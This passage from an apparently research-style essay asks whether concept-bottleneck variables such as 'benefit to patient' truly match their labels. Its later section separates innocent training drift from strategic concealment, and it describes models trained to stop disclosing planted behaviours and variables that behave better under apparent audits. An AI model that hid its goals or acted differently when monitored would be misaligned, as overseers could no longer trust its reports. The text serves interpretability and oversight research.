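Espinosa Zarlenga argues that an explanation is useful even if it covers only part of a prediction. This holds for some questions about goals. If correcting "benefit to patient" changes a model's recommendations in the right direction, its recommendations depend on something like benefit. But a claim about what a system pursues is usually also a claim about which consideration decides the outcome when several conflict, and a partial explanation can omit that consideration.

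Espinosa Zarlenga also considers the worry that leakage helps a model exploit misleading coincidences in its training data. The paper accepts this worry as legitimate and does not try to disprove it, but treats it as a general weakness of neural networks. That is a fair reply to someone choosing between a concept-based model and an ordinary one, but it is less help to someone who trusts a variable because it is named "benefit to patient". An ordinary network displays no such name for them to trust.

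Interventions are best at showing whether the predictor uses a variable. If overwriting the variable never changes the output, the variable is not driving it, although the same information could still reach the predictor by another path. If the output does change, the predictor uses the variable, but the intervention doesn't reveal what the encoder had stored there. To address that gap, researchers could run the same intervention on cases where benefit and revenue conflict and compare the encoder's value with both.

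A high leakage score can be a sign that a variable does not match its label, but a low score does not show that it does. If the hospital's recorded decisions had followed benefit in half of the cases where benefit and revenue conflicted, and revenue in the other half, a variable that computed only revenue would be exactly as informative about those decisions as the panel's label. Its concepts-task score would therefore be 0.

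These checks all work better when someone has thought of the rival. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, try to detect a concept missing from the list by looking for contradictions in how concepts relate. Suppose the list includes benefit and short hospital stays, which tend to go together, but omits revenue, which rises with benefit and falls when stays are short. In the paper's terms, revenue "frustrates" the pair.

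The researchers look for such contradictions by comparing a model's named concepts with unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder, counting only directions that affect the task. In 600 synthetic datasets, the score from this comparison rose when a missing concept contradicted the relations among the named ones. Bottleneck models were also less accurate in those cases and predicted their named concepts less well. The score fell when the researchers added the missing concept in two real tasks, detecting sarcastic headlines and telling gulls from terns, though the evidence there was borderline (p = 0.049).

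This score would miss a hidden goal that agrees with all the named concepts, which is the kind most easily mistaken for them. If revenue rose with both benefit and short stays, for example, there would be no contradiction to find.

### Drift and concealment

In the hospital example, the losses alone explain the drift. Revenue helps predict the recorded decisions, and the concept loss allows some departure from the panel's labels, so training makes the variable depend partly on revenue. This would happen even if nobody ever looked at the variable, and it doesn't require the model to represent the panel, the people who read the variable, or its own objective.

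Concealment is a stronger claim, that the variable departs from its name because of what a reader would conclude from it. To do this strategically, a system needs information about who reads the variable or what they do with it, and an aim that a misleading value would serve. Accurate information must also reach the output by some other path, or the misleading value would worsen the system's own decisions. A knee x-ray model whose only input is the image has no information about its readers, but a language model agent might if its instructions describe how people monitor it.

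Training can also teach a system to hide something without any strategy on the system's part. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in models that often disclosed them when questioned, so the researchers added a separate stage of training against disclosure. They collected conversations in which a model had revealed its behaviour, rewrote the replies to remove the revealing parts, and trained on the result. Disclosure became much rarer, and rarer still when training also penalised the original replies, but the behaviours remained. The models learned to hide the behaviours separately from learning the behaviours themselves. The researchers trained them to do so because they expect that more capable models might hide misalignment competently.

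Something similar could happen to bottleneck variables by accident. Suppose the hospital checks whether each new model's "benefit to patient" variable also encodes revenue, discards the models that fail and keeps the first that passes. That model may have no drift, or it may have drift that the audit cannot detect. For example, it could mark conflicts with slightly uncertain values while keeping perfect concept accuracy. A training penalty based on a leakage score has the same weakness if the score misses some kinds of leakage. The surviving variable would look as if someone had designed it to deceive, although neither the hospital nor the model had that aim.

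The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the mismatch is ordinary drift, it should shrink when the hospital adds revenue to the list of concepts, because encoding revenue in the benefit variable would then do less to reduce the task loss. Some mismatch may remain, since Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage between concepts even with a complete list. If the mismatch is strategic concealment, the variable should match its label better in cases that appear to be audits than in otherwise identical cases that do not. A mismatch that stays the same regardless of cues about monitoring gives no reason to suspect concealment, but the variable is still just as unreliable a guide to the system's goals.
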